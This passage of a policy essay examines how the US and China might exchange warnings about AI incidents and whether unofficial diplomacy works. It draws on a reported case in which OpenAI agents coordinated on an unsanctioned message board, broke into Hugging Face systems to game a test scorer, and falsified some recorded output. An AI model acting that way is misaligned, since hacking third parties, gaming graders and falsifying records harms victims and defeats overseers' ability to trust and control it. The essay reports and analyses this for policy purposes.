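If OpenAI had told the US government on 20 July, and Washington had warned Beijing the same day, the Chinese company could have closed any accounts and replaced any passwords that the agents still held. Beijing would also have learned that the developer had stopped the test, so it would not have needed to prepare for a second wave.

The warning could have included some proof. The two American companies confirmed that they were investigating the same break-in by comparing stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. A government could check a warning the same way, by comparing a list of stolen credentials from the sender with what its own company had found. A match would show that the sender had seen the intruder's records, but not that nobody had ordered the attack, because a spy agency that had run it would have the same list.

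Evidence about orders took much longer. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how an automatic scorer would grade their test so they could trick it into passing them.

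A suspicious government could find reasons to reject this account. Agents had falsified some of the recorded output in about 7% of the transcripts, although *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the falsifications as easily noticed tests and adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. METR had to rely for much of the reading on AI systems that it said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR thinks OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, but Beijing would have to trust an American organisation on that. Beijing would presumably want to send its own investigators, and the United States would be very reluctant to let them into a leading laboratory.

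First explanations can also be wrong. When OpenAI announced the incident, it said that its agent had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers to the test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents could already produce the answers and that most of them were after the scorer. The two companies' early accounts of how the agents got in also differed. These discrepancies mattered little between two American firms, and Hugging Face's chief executive said at once that he saw no malicious intent. Between Washington and Beijing, a changed account would look like a lie. A first warning would do better to list what the agents did and what the developer has stopped, and leave the agents' motives for later.

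The delay in July came from a failure to notice, which a duty to report cannot fix. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by a security policy centre in Geneva, recommends that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. It would have met that deadline even though the attack had ended a week earlier.

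In that first week, the victim's government has more information to share than the developer's. Bessent described a channel for warnings about one's own models, but China would have needed it to ask whether the agents were American. Washington could then have asked each American developer and passed on the technical details. Those details would have mattered, since OpenAI read Hugging Face's public announcement and still did not suspect its own agents.

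#### What experts could settle in advance

Unofficial experts could have worked out much of the warning's content beforehand, starting with what counts as an incident, though they could not have sent it. The GCSP article's list of critical incidents includes autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and "behaviors outside intended limits". The second phrase would cover what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but also many trivial cases in which an agent cheats on a test. Experts who have run such tests could review old cases together and decide which ones a foreign government would have needed to hear about.

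They could also catch rules that won't work in practice. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel for malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and unintended effects across borders. It would leave clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state to other channels. That division depends on knowing the cause, which nobody does on the second day of the hypothetical break-in, so a Chinese official who suspects the CIA would not know which channel to use. A rule based on what the victim can see, such as a large automated attack of unknown origin, would avoid this problem.

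Before the September talks, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing body to agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The body would include technical officials and people from industry. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They take this as proof that the two countries can sustain a narrow, regular dialogue that both find useful. The agreement has lasted, but it did not prevent the confusion after the Hainan collision, and China suspended talks under it, along with other channels, in 2022.

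A review after the event might be the most valuable of the four functions, because each side could test the other's account once tempers had cooled. The experts could practice such a review using the published July records, with names changed as in Schneider's games.

The warning's effect would also depend on whether its readers believed that AI agents could do such a thing unprompted. Officials who shared the Geneva delegation's view in 2024 would probably have taken the warning for a clumsy excuse. Years of unofficial discussion about loss of control may have changed some minds, but the incident itself seems to have changed more. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 29 August, three days after the investigators published their findings, a newspaper run by China's science ministry printed a long article that drew on them. This public evidence had reached Chinese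 officials without any diplomacy, and the newspaper told its readers that agents could already take dangerous actions that no human had instructed.

### Research on whether unofficial diplomacy works

Most research on this kind of diplomacy has studied wars. Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, made the first statistical comparison of official and unofficial mediators (outsiders who try to help the parties settle) across many conflicts. Official mediators tended to be the most effective, which he attributed to their greater leverage and resources. Governments, for example, can offer aid or threaten sanctions. He also found that official and unofficial mediators can do better together than either can alone. This fits the Tajik case, where the unofficial Dialogue continued alongside the UN's negotiations.

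A simple count of successes would have misled Böhmelt, because mediators don't choose conflicts at random. If governments stepped in mainly where both sides were already tired of fighting, they would look effective whatever they did. Böhmelt therefore used a two-stage method that first estimates which conflicts attract mediators and then adjusts the results for that. The adjustment depends on the estimate, so it can't account for factors the data don't record, such as a leader's private decision to give up.

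Later work gives another reason for caution about counting meetings. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Ukraine and Elsewhere, Is Third-Party Diplomacy Helpful in Ending Wars?* (2025) introduces the research of Eric Min, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who compiled day-by-day records of negotiations in wars between states since the early nineteenth century. Since 1945, outsiders have brought about far more of these negotiations, and talks they pushed for were much weaker predictors of a war's end than talks the warring states began themselves. Weaker countries were especially likely to be pushed into talks that came to nothing. By that standard, the 2026 dialogue, which the two presidents wanted, has better prospects than one other countries had urged on them.

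Neither Böhmelt nor Min measured whether anyone understood the other side better. Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage came closer in a 2005 study of students from different ethnic groups in Sri Lanka. A year after a four-day peace workshop, those who had attended showed more empathy for the other groups than similar students who had not, and gave more money to help poor children from those groups. This is decent evidence that a short meeting can have a lasting effect on the people who attend, but it doesn't show whether the meeting had any effect on their governments.

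There are several reasons why these results may not carry over to AI:

- Böhmelt studied mediators between enemies. Brookings and CISS each belong to one of the two sides, and nobody mediates between them.
- A ceasefire is a visible success. If talks on AI work, a crisis fails to happen, and it might not have happened anyway.
- The leverage that made official mediators effective counts for less when the parties are the two most powerful states in the world. It also counts for less when the problem is a mistake about facts.
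- Much of the wider literature concerns wars inside one country. GPPAC (2018), a review by a peacebuilding network of how well diplomacy on several tracks works, deals only with such conflicts.
- Warring parties usually know whether their own troops attacked. In July an AI developer did not know that about its own agents.

Conveners could test their claims more directly by asking each participant, before and after a round of talks, to predict how the other team would define a term or respond to a scenario, then comparing the predictions with the real answers. They could also ask experts who had never attended the same questions. No convener appears to have published such a test, though it would be inexpensive and would reveal few secrets. The test would measure only the participants' understanding, so somebody would have to repeat it with officials who had read the reports to find out whether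 they understood the other side better too.

### Objections to dialogue

Few published critics want the United States and China to stop talking about AI altogether. More often, they doubt that a particular forum works or object to its cost. The 2024 article in China-US Focus called an AI hotline "of questionable value" because earlier crisis lines had worked so badly, but it expected good results from unofficial talks. Governments have sometimes gone further than these critics. The Pentagon stopped paying for the nuclear talks, and the Trump administration let the official AI dialogue lapse. Hass says he has heard scepticism about Track 2 both inside government and since leaving it.

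#### Talk in place of action

One complaint about these dialogues is that a government can cite them as evidence that it is acting on AI, while companies release stronger models and the meetings lead only to agreements to meet again. The complaint has some force, because the only result in the two years after Geneva was one sentence on nuclear weapons.

Defenders of talks can reply that a government can both hold talks and make policy at home. In June 2026, a month after agreeing to the new dialogue, Trump signed the order that lets developers give the government early access to their models. MacCarthy and Schonander think the order helps the talks because American officials now have a policy of their own to describe. And when a government misreads an event, the action that matters is a message between governments.

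Even so, the critics are right about problems that a country can solve alone. OpenAI could have watched its agents more closely and isolated them better without consulting Beijing, and it did both after the break-in. If officials spend a year negotiating how to report such incidents and neglect the rules that would prevent them, the dialogue has done some harm.

#### Intelligence gathering

Some former American officials see learning about China as a reason to hold talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, says that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Former officials quoted there thought even dialogue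 for its own sake would serve national security, a stronger claim than Edelman makes for his own meetings.

Chu's argument is an answer to Americans who fear that the talks mostly benefit Chinese intelligence, but a Chinese security official would cite the same argument to keep engineers from attending. If each side attends to find weaknesses in the other, both will send people who know little and say little, and the meetings won't correct anyone's mistakes.

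However, both sides can gain from some of what they learn about each other. An American who learns that Chinese developers test their models for loss of control has less reason to fear a reckless rival, and China loses nothing. Disclosing where a power grid is weak, by contrast, could harm the country that discloses it. Participants can also refuse requests. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking ability, and that Amodei refused. The request did not oblige him to reveal anything, though he presumably learned from it how much the Chinese side wanted the model.

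#### Paying for the meeting

Critics in Washington also worry that China will demand concessions from the United States in exchange for a dialogue that both countries need. In Geneva, the Chinese delegates sought looser limits on technology and proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus. They got neither, as far as anyone has reported. In 2026 Washington kept chip controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc reported, and then tightened them. The public record therefore gives little support to the fear that Washington loosened chip controls to secure the talks. A less visible concession, such as a decision not to impose a sanction, would be hard to detect.

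MacCarthy and Schonander want to remove the temptation by making the dialogue an exchange instead of a negotiation. Each side would describe how it tests models for risks such as cyberattacks or help with weapons, and what it does about the results. Neither would make its safeguards conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan. Chinese officials can fear having to make concessions to get a meeting as much as American officials do, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict China's open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore also keep those models out of any bargaining.

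Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants the talks to go further and produce agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, while Washington keeps tightening its export controls. The two proposals suit different problems. Countries can correct mistakes about each other's testing by exchanging information, without any bargain. But exchanging information gives neither side a reason to make a sacrifice it wasn't already going to make, and pausing development would be a very large sacrifice.

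#### When both sides understand each other

Talks may also reveal that there was no misunderstanding. At the Geneva meeting, the Chinese delegates may have understood the Americans perfectly but cared more about chips than about runaway AI. Hass blames the poor result on bad preparation, and MacCarthy and Schonander blame it on mismatched delegations. Both explanations imply that a better-run meeting would have gone well, but the delegates' priorities might still have differed. Understanding can also increase competition. If an American delegate explains that the United States intends to stay ahead, the Chinese delegates will understand and may ask their government for a larger budget.

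Knowing that a conflict is real is still useful, because officials can stop looking for agreement where there is none. Xiao Qian had earlier called rebuilding trust the only viable way forward, but argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. The later position is more realistic, because two countries can want opposite outcomes in a technological race and still both lose if one retaliates for an accident.

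The hypothetical break-in would be a case of this kind if neither government wanted a confrontation. If one did, it could use a runaway agent as a pretext, and even a prompt and accurate warning would not help.
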